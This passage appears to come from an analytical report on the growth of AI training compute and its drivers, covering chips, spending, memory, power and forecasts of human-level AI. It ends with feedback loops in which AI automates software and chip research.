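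With the more recent figure of 1.49×, hardware improvement's share of the growth rises to 25 per cent. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies a hardware improvement of 1.5× by investment growth of 2.5× to get about 4× a year, which makes the share 31 per cent. In all these estimates, most of the growth came from more hardware time.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a recent, small-scale example. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. It shipped about 65 per cent more chips, and the average chip was about 21 per cent faster. The increase in the number of chips therefore accounts for 72 per cent of the doubling.

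Improvements in hardware cost-effectiveness can save a great deal of money even if they account for only a small share of the logarithm of compute growth. At 1.3× a year, hardware becomes 14 times as cost-effective in ten years, so without that improvement a developer would have needed 14 times the budget to do the same training.

### Dally's ten-million-fold rise

Dally divides the growth differently. He starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012 that set off the present boom in AI, and ends with a GPT model of about 2024. Training compute rose ten-million-fold between them, or 3.8× a year over twelve years. He attributes a factor of 5,000 to each GPU becoming faster and the remaining factor of 2,000 to using more GPUs:

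10,000,000 = 5,000 × 2,000

On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for 53 per cent of the growth and more chips for 47 per cent. The factor of 3 that Dally credits to process technology accounts for ln(3) / ln(10,000,000) = 1.10 / 16.1, or about 7 per cent. Both attributions depend on how the gains were measured. The 5,000-fold gain compares 32-bit with 4-bit arithmetic at peak speed and counts two joined dies as one chip. The factor of 3 measures performance per watt, so it misses most of the growth in the number of transistors.

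The talk contains enough detail to check whether a 5,000-fold gain can apply to training. AlexNet took two GPUs about two weeks, or four GPU-weeks. Two thousand times as much is 8,000 GPU-weeks, or about 670 GPUs running for twelve weeks, but Dally says that a single training run uses thousands of GPUs. The 4-bit speed he counts applies mainly to running finished models, and developers in 2024 still trained mostly in 16 bits.

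Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes it about 250 times as fast as the K20X of 2012. If each chip became 250 times faster, the remaining factor of 40,000 must come from more chips, longer runs and better utilisation. That comes to 160,000 GPU-weeks, or about 13,000 GPUs running for twelve weeks, which is much more realistic. Faster chips then account for about a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, not far from the 27 per cent in Epoch AI's breakdown.

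If the factor of 3 is right, the share of process technology stays at 7 per cent in this version. Even if process technology explained the whole 30-fold rise in transistors per GPU, including the part that comes from the second die, its share would be only 21 per cent.

### How long a run can last

The physical limits described earlier, on the energy used per operation and the number of bits used to represent each number, constrain price-performance. Most of the other factors will reach industrial or financial limits before physical ones.

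For the length of a run, the limit is economic. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. Let L be the length of the run in years and g the combined rate at which chips and algorithms improve. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gL), so the result is proportional to:

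L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, which gives g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 and a best length of 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If training runs keep lengthening at their present rate, they will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the best length is only 4.6 months. Developers can also relax this limit on length by adding new chips or better methods during a run.

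If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute will grow 5 / 1.4 = 3.6× a year. To keep growth at 5×, developers would have to add chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers can build larger clusters or spread a run over several, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

### Money

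Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft do much of the spending on AI data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what these four companies plan to invest in buildings and equipment in 2026. The planned total was at least $640 billion in January, $720 to $745 billion in July and $720 to $740 billion in October. The slight fall in October came from Microsoft, which cut its plan by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries". In the third quarter, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

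However, the companies can no longer increase this spending much out of current income. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts their investment in the first nine months of 2026 at $497 billion and the cash from their operations at $498 billion. In the same months of 2025, they invested $257 billion and generated $402 billion in cash from operations. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have stopped buying back their own shares.

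Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could invest $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover.

Even that upper estimate is only about 1.6 times the plans for 2026, whereas the cost of training runs has been growing 3.5× a year. Training costs can grow faster than total investment for a while if the largest runs take a growing share of it. That share seems to have room to grow, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on research compute. But it can't grow indefinitely. Worldwide AI computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year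 covered by Epoch AI's latest estimate. At that rate, if the compute used by the largest run grows 5× a year, its share of the world's capacity nearly doubles each year. If that share started at one per cent, the largest run would need all the world's capacity after about seven years.

### Memory, packaging and wafers

When parts are scarce, buyers can't immediately get more AI chips by spending more. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the logic dies with data. A factory then mounts both side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS, and most leading AI chips depend on it.

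In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging (CoWoS) capacity but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced logic wafers, according to Epoch AI. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC responded by raising its CoWoS capacity from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (the midpoints of analysts' ranges).

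Memory then became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out, and forecasts that the shortage will continue through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, memory made up two-thirds of component costs.

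Better technology has done less to relieve this shortage than to speed up arithmetic. Between 2010 and 2023, the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every four years, while their speed at 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years. Designers have therefore had to put more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

Logic wafers have constrained AI chip production less, because AI companies can outbid the makers of phones and personal computers for them. They could increase their use about eightfold, from 12 per cent of the supply, before they took all of it. If AI chip output grew 2.5× a year, its recent rate, and the computing power from each wafer stayed the same, they would reach that point in a little over two years. Better chips and new factories will lengthen that period, but Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a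 more serious bottleneck as Nvidia moves its next generation of chips to the 3 nm process.

All these limits are industrial. Manufacturers know how to make more memory, packages and wafers, but they have to build the factories first. This has already slowed the growth of total supply. Epoch AI found that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

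### Electric power

The energy a chip needs for each operation depends on physics, and it has been falling more slowly than compute has grown. Epoch AI found in 2023 that AI chips doubled their operations per unit of energy every three years, or 1.26× a year. If training runs need 3.6 times as much computing speed each year, their power demand grows by 3.6 / 1.26 = 2.86× a year. At that rate, a run that draws 100 megawatts would be followed three years later by one that draws about 2.3 gigawatts.

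Records of actual machines show somewhat slower growth. In a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, summarised by Human Progress, the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× and their power demand doubled each year. If that trend continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the AI chips sold worldwide by January 2026 had the computing power of 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts of electricity. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. The largest single site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. It would need about one gigawatt at the worldwide average of roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100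 equivalent.

Builders have kept up so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year, which is nearly the rate needed if training runs stay the same length. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so the sites that could host the largest runs of 2028 have to be under construction by the end of 2026. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The difficulty is again industrial, because developers need generators, grid connections and cooling equipment in the same place at the same time. Spreading a run over several sites reduces the electrical power needed at each but not the total.

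### Whether AI compute follows Moore's Law

Training compute doubles every five or six months, much faster than the two-year doubling of transistor counts under Moore's Law. Over the twelve years of Dally's comparison, doubling every two years would have given a 64-fold gain, but training compute grew ten-million-fold. The two trends are alike only in that both were exponential and fairly steady, and much of the growth in training compute came from larger budgets.

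The number of transistors on an Nvidia GPU rose nearly 30-fold in those years, doubling about every two and a half years. But Moore counted components on a single piece of silicon, or die, and the B200 has two. Each die has about 15 times as many transistors as the K20X, a doubling every three years. Growth in transistor density has slowed as well, so the claim fails in these senses too.

AI hardware has followed Moore's Law most closely in speed and price-performance. The 32-bit speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years up to 2023, and price-performance has doubled every 1.7 years since then. Both are near the two-year doubling time of Moore's Law, though they reflect better circuits as well as smaller transistors, and the price also depends on Nvidia's margin. The amount of hardware time that developers buy for a training run has grown much faster.

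## Forecasts that extrapolate compute

Since the 1970s, forecasters have used the growth of computing power to estimate when machines will match human abilities. They combine a curve for the compute available each year, a rule that relates compute to capability, and a threshold that stands for human-level performance. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is:

years = ln(compute required / compute available now) / ln(yearly growth factor)

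Moore's Law affects the growth factor in these forecasts through price-performance. A forecaster who asks when a cheap computer will match the brain relies on price-performance alone, while one who asks what the richest developer can train also counts growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. With these added sources of growth, chips matter less and an error in the threshold shifts the forecast date less. If compute doubles every two years, a threshold set ten times too low makes the date 6.6 years too early. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the same error makes it ten months too early.

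### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based its threshold on the retina, nerve tissue that researchers understood well.

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
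3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once a computer powerful enough to run them cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. By his data, the doubling time of computer performance had shrunk from two years after World War II to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. He rated an AI researcher's computer in 1998 at 500 MIPS, which is 17.6 doublings short of the power required. Those doublings would take until 2016 at 12 months each, 2024 at 18 months and 2033 at two years.

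He credited miniaturisation with making components faster and less power-hungry as well as more numerous, so his forecast relied on Dennard scaling. He knew that engineers were predicting trouble, but they had also done so in the 1970s, and the industry had found solutions. He correctly predicted that existing techniques would take chip features below 0.1 micrometres, but wrongly expected components based on quantum interference to begin taking over after that. Even so, consumer graphics cards of the mid-2020s perform roughly 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second and cost one or two thousand dollars. His hardware forecast was about right if we generously count each of those operations as equal to one of his general-purpose instructions.

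Moravec's bigger mistake was about spending. He doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when millions of people were available. Yet he also described why someone might spend the money. A large computer at the factory could learn from huge training sets, and the maker could copy the result into any number of cheaper machines. AI developers now work this way, and they spend far more than $20 million on a single training run.

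As evidence that capability follows compute, Moravec cited AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful in that period, but AI researchers, short of money, kept working with about 1 MIPS. Their computers then doubled in power every year, and programs began to read text and recognise speech. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the median researcher's computer was supposed to set the pace. If so, he pointed out, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec's extrapolation has no term for the number of researchers or the quality of their ideas.

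His forecasts changed considerably over the years, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004).

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Project costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
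| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose 100-fold, while the amount he expected people to spend on it fell more than a million-fold. In 1974 he found that the cost of a transistor was dropping 100-fold each decade. At that rate, the higher estimate adds ten years to the forecast and the smaller budget adds more than thirty. The date therefore depended more on expected spending than on his estimate of the brain. He also allowed extra time for software, since in a 2003 article he expected robots to reach human-scale intelligence "before 2050".

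### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil used a higher threshold and assumed faster growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. (A list of his milestones in the magazine Computerwoche gives 2020 for the $1,000 machine.) The drop from $1,000 to one cent over those 14 years is 16.6 halvings, or one about every ten months. He assumed the same pace in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), where he predicted a billionfold gain in computation per dollar within 25 years.

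He could therefore treat errors in the threshold as minor. In a debate in 2000, he said that his date would slip by nine years if he had underestimated the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand, and by 26 years if he had underestimated it by a factor of a billion. These delays are shorter than the 10 and 30 years that a constant doubling time of one year would give, because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking.

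The doubling time lengthened instead of shortening. At the doubling time of 2.1 years that Epoch AI measured for AI chips, the gain over 25 years is about 4,000-fold, not a billionfold. The graphics cards that roughly met Moravec's target fell short of Kurzweil's by a factor of about a hundred. The successors to Moore's Law that Kurzweil was counting on have not improved as fast as his forecast required.

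Kurzweil acknowledged that software was the more disputed half of his forecast. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he expected engineers to design the software largely by studying the brain, but today's language models owe much more to training on text than to neuroscience. His best-known date is 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by then. If that turns out nearly right, larger budgets and better algorithms will have made up for computing price-performance that grew much more slowly than he expected.

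### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, explicitly included budgets and algorithms in her forecast. In her 2020 report, she estimated when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She put the probability at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

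Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the compute needed to run a mind. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one, which is far larger, and because nobody knew the figure she spread her probability over several guesses, the "biological anchors". The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, stands for all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. Others start with a neural network about as powerful as the brain and multiply:

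training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle factor could be one second if the system learns by predicting the next word, or years if it has to learn from the results of long projects. Increasing it from one second to 1,000 seconds multiplies the required compute by 1,000.

Cotra projected effective compute by multiplying spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared her assumptions with data that John Crox had compiled from Epoch AI. Her growth rates for spending and price-performance were close to the data. She did not account for training runs getting longer, and she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 1.3× a year, but the measured figure was 3×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the 3.6× she expected.

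According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast required growth of roughly twelve orders of magnitude. This takes 21.6 years at the forecast's rate of 3.6× a year, and 11.7 years at the corrected rate of 10.7×. Correcting only the algorithmic rate reduces the wait to 13 years.

Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on this part. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years, because researchers can optimise for a narrow test more easily than for a transformative system. Her caution was reasonable, but it made the estimate worse. Gundlach's work suggests this is partly because algorithms such as the Transformer help much more at large scale than at the scale of AlexNet. However, the 3× figure is uncertain, and part of it may result from the growth in compute.

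She later found that she had also set the starting price of compute nearly ten times too high. At the rates she used, that error equals eight years of progress in chips, but less than two years of growth in effective compute.

The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law continues. Astral Codex Ten replied that this hardly matters, because AI seems on track to reach human level before chips stop improving. Cotra's figures support that reply for the first decades. She expected price-performance to double every two and a half years, or grow 1.32× a year. Without that improvement, total growth falls from 3.6× to 2.7× a year, and the twelve orders of magnitude take 27.5 years instead of 21.6. But spending can't grow for that long, as Cotra recognised. Once it levels off, any growth still needed has to come from chips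 and algorithms alone, so Nostalgebraist's criticism applies better to the later dates in her distribution.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 per cent and moved her median to 2040. She had lowered her threshold for transformative AI to AI that could automate most AI research, which she now thought developers could train on short examples. Even this forecast seems to have been too slow. In early 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the forecasts for software engineering she had made in January already felt much too conservative.

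### Whether compute can fix a date

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that forecasts that extrapolate compute cannot give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as a mind with human-level general abilities. He argues this in a dialogue with a fictional Moravec of 1988, who forecasts AGI for about 2010. At the time, the real Moravec expected affordable hardware in 2020 or 2030.

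*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph available compute, but they can barely measure knowledge and know almost nothing about the compute requirement, so an accurate compute curve doesn't help them predict the date. Yudkowsky says the hardware forecast he discusses was nearly perfect, with supercomputers reaching 10¹³ operations per second in 2008, but AGI did not follow.

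Yudkowsky also rejects the brain as an anchor. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in a long sequence of fast steps. A fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible. He is therefore confident that a builder who understood intelligence could match the brain with fewer operations, but one who didn't might need far more.

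The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the comments that compute still deserves most of a forecaster's attention. Progress in AI depends on compute, research labour and time. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, and much of the progress in software had come from adapting it to larger machines. He thought Moravec's method looked rather good in hindsight. The end of Dennard scaling had surprised Moravec, and AI capabilities were years behind his forecasts, but the AI boom came at roughly the range of compute he had pointed to.

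Shulman gives up an exact date but can still use compute to estimate which years are most likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, developers cross 1.18 orders of magnitude annually, and the chance of reaching the threshold is about 12 per cent a year. If only algorithms improve, at 3× a year, the chance is about 5 per cent. Holden Karnofsky defends Cotra in a similar way in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

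Another commenter objected that a roughly constant research staff doesn't mean constant algorithms, because researchers add to knowledge every year. Experiments with chess programs indicate that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of the same win by a factor of well over 1,000, but the old program could not have reached the standard of 2015 with any practical amount of compute. Software therefore looks more important than hardware for reaching a new result such as AGI, though hardware looks more important for matching an old one.

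Yudkowsky's objection defeats claims to know the year AGI will arrive, and Moravec's shifting dates support it, but it doesn't show that compute is uninformative. Astral Codex Ten notes that the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected had not happened by February 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends. Current forecasts still suggest that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra's median.

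### Measuring capability in hours

Some recent forecasters set the threshold by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, rather than by comparison with the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then measures how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

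From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3× a year. The AI Futures Project uses the horizon to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). It defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers.

The horizon depends on the chosen reliability and the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, the 50 per cent horizon will be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90 per cent reliability, it predicts hours or days. METR can't measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. Forecasts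 of horizons of weeks or months therefore extend the curve beyond the range where anyone can check it.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use this measure to ask what happens if developers can't keep increasing compute at the old rate. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, A algorithmic efficiency and E the compute that researchers use for experiments. Then:

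Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

The first equation says that the horizon depends on effective compute. The second is the research equation from the study of chips, with experimental compute in place of researchers. In the long run, it makes the growth rate of A equal to λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g:

growth rate of Y = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × g

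The elasticity is the percentage change in the horizon for each 1% change in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that it was constant because compute and the horizon had both grown at constant rates. With a constant elasticity, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The researchers tested whether the elasticity is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same algorithms throughout and varies only in compute. They estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Correcting for inefficient ratios of data to model size raised this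 to 95 per cent. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. The gains seemed to flatten at the largest sizes.

The slope can also be used to estimate algorithmic progress. For example, for a horizon to grow 3.3× a year, effective compute must grow by a factor of 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14. If training compute grew 3.9×, algorithms supplied the remaining 3.5×. Whitfill and colleagues get the same 3.5× from their own data, close to the 3× that Ho's group found in 2024. Unlike Ho's group, they count improvements made after initial training. But their 95 per cent interval runs from about 2× to 37× a year, so the agreement is only weak evidence for these estimates.

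The forecast starts from an estimate of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, based on tax filings and Epoch AI's data. It then applies the company's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. On that path, compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The forecast depends on Moore's Law because it assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. If chips improve more slowly, the delays will be longer.

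A 50 per cent horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would slip by one year and one due in 2032 by four. Flattening returns would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for them, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

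The main weakness is that compute and the horizon grew together, so the data can't show that one caused the other, as with research effort and Moore's Law. The proportional result comes from assuming that only experimental compute improves algorithms. If algorithms instead improved at 3.5× a year regardless, halving the growth rate of compute from 3.9× would reduce the growth rate of effective compute by only about a quarter. If human researchers are added to the model, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent, because staff numbers have grown much more slowly than compute. The assumption of constant growth is also doubtful, since Astral Codex Ten points to faster growth in time horizons from about 2024, when models began to use more compute while answering.

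Forecasts of a slowdown can also be too pessimistic. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk published a scenario in which memory bandwidth limited training compute to a threefold increase by 2030, and GPT-5 arrived in 2040. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and by then Grok 4's training had used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's. The scenario tied total compute to the bandwidth of memory devices, but a developer who buys more chips also gets more memory with them.

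### The wait for a thousandfold gain

How much a slowdown in chip improvement matters depends on which other sources of growth continue. Suppose a forecaster thinks some capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, and the wait is ln(1,000) / ln(15) = 6.91 / 2.71, or about 2.6 years.

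The 5× is the product of 1.3× from price-performance and 3.85× from larger budgets, including longer training runs. The table shows the effect of removing each factor in turn. In the "steady" column, algorithms improve 3× a year regardless of compute. In the "dependent" column, their growth rate falls in proportion to that of compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. In the column between them, half of algorithmic progress depends on compute.

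| Case | Compute growth per year | Years, steady | Years, half dependent | Years, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and budgets both grow | 5× | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| No better chips | 3.85× | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| No larger budgets | 1.3× | 5.1 | 7.7 | 15.6 |
| Neither | 1× | 6.3 | 12.6 | Practically never |

If budgets stop growing, compute grows 1.3× a year instead of 5×, which is 16 per cent of its former rate on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.3 / ln 5). Algorithmic progress that depends on compute then slows from 3× a year to 3^0.16, or 1.2×. The wait is 15.6 years if this slowdown happens at once, and about 13 years if it happens gradually, as in the study's own equation with λ = 1.

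Algorithms keep improving in the last case too. With λ = 1, the returns to research r are ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68, so a thousandfold gain needs cumulative experiments to grow by a factor of 1,000^(1/0.68), or about 25,000. Because compute had been growing fivefold a year, all experiments so far add up to seven or eight months' worth at the present rate. If that rate stayed constant, algorithms would improve sevenfold in ten years, but the thousandfold gain would take about 15,000 years. The calculation leaves out AI systems that do the research themselves.

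If only chip progress stops, the gain arrives less than six months later in every column, as long as developers can pay for the additional hardware. Once budgets stop growing, better chips bring the gain forward by more than a year if algorithms improve steadily, and by about five years if half of algorithmic progress depends on compute. If all of it does, the gain takes one or two decades with better chips and has no realistic prospect of arriving without them. Moore's Law therefore matters much more to forecasts that run past the end of the spending boom than to forecasts for the next few years, which depend mainly on spending and algorithms.

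## Whether AI could speed up both software and chips

The forecasts with the longest waits assume that AI systems do no research. If they did, more efficient software would let a developer run more of them on the same chips, and better chips would also let it run more. The research workforce would then grow as a result of its own work, which never happened with Intel's engineers. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought divide this feedback into three loops, which differ mainly in how much physical work they involve.

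### Software, chip technology and chip production

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the methods developers apply after the main training. In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking that researchers now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of factories makes better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. The table combines figures from Forethought with the estimates of r, the returns to research, in its *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025).

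| Loop | Time lag | Physical work that remains | Room before physical limits | r | Chance that it accelerates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for later changes | Hardly any beyond running the computers | 10¹²-fold | About 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | Experiments, refitting factories, manufacture | 10⁶-fold | About 4, less near the limits | 65% |
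| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Mining, transport, construction, operation | 10⁵-fold on Earth's energy | Above 1 | 80% |

The percentages are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, war and any decision to slow down.

The estimates of how much room for improvement remains are even rougher. For software, Forethought supposes that training the first AI as capable as a top human takes 10²⁹ FLOP, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human efficiency would give a factor of 10⁵, and the other 10⁷ is a guess about how far software could surpass the brain. For chips, the present kind of technology could provide only a factor of about 100. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit with a switch that nobody manufactures yet.

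The loops also run at different speeds. In the two years it might take to build a factory, a developer could train eight generations of models if each took three months. Forethought therefore expects the software loop to start first and the production loop last. It also thinks the longer delays would shrink as AI improved.

### What happens when r exceeds 1

As the research equation for chips showed, progress accelerates when a technology does its own research and r is above 1, because the extra research more than offsets the growing difficulty. How sharply it accelerates depends on how far r exceeds 1.

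If the AI workforce grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the speed of progress by 2^(1 − 1/r). The table applies this to three values of r, assuming a fixed number of chips and no duplicated work. The last two columns show how long progress takes to become ten times as fast as at the start.

| r | Change in speed with each doubling | Efficiency gain before progress is ten times as fast | Time if efficiency first grows 3× a year | Time if it first grows 10× a year |
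|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16% slower | Never | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | 12% faster | 1,000,000-fold | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.9 | 39% faster | 130-fold | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

If r is only slightly above 1, progress would therefore accelerate slowly and could use up half of the room for improvement before the acceleration became dramatic. As software approached its limits, r would also fall. Human population growth is a precedent for an acceleration that ends. By Forethought's figures, the population's doubling time shrank from 1,100 years at the start of the common era to 40 years after 1960, and growth has since slowed.

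Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. Forethought cites Epoch AI's values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. After allowing for the compute that experiments need, Eth and Davidson consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range for r.

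In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report newer central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed at such values after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The paper's many co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

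All these values of r have the same problem as the data on algorithmic progress, because compute grew along with research. Gundlach and colleagues argued that much of the measured progress came from running algorithms at larger scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes their estimates that efficiency in initial training grew about 2.5× a year at the largest scale but only 1.5× at small scale. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is 44 per cent of the first. If the slower rate is the better guide to progress with a fixed number of chips, an r of 1.9 falls to 0.84 and an r of 1.2 to 0.53, and neither is high enough to produce acceleration.

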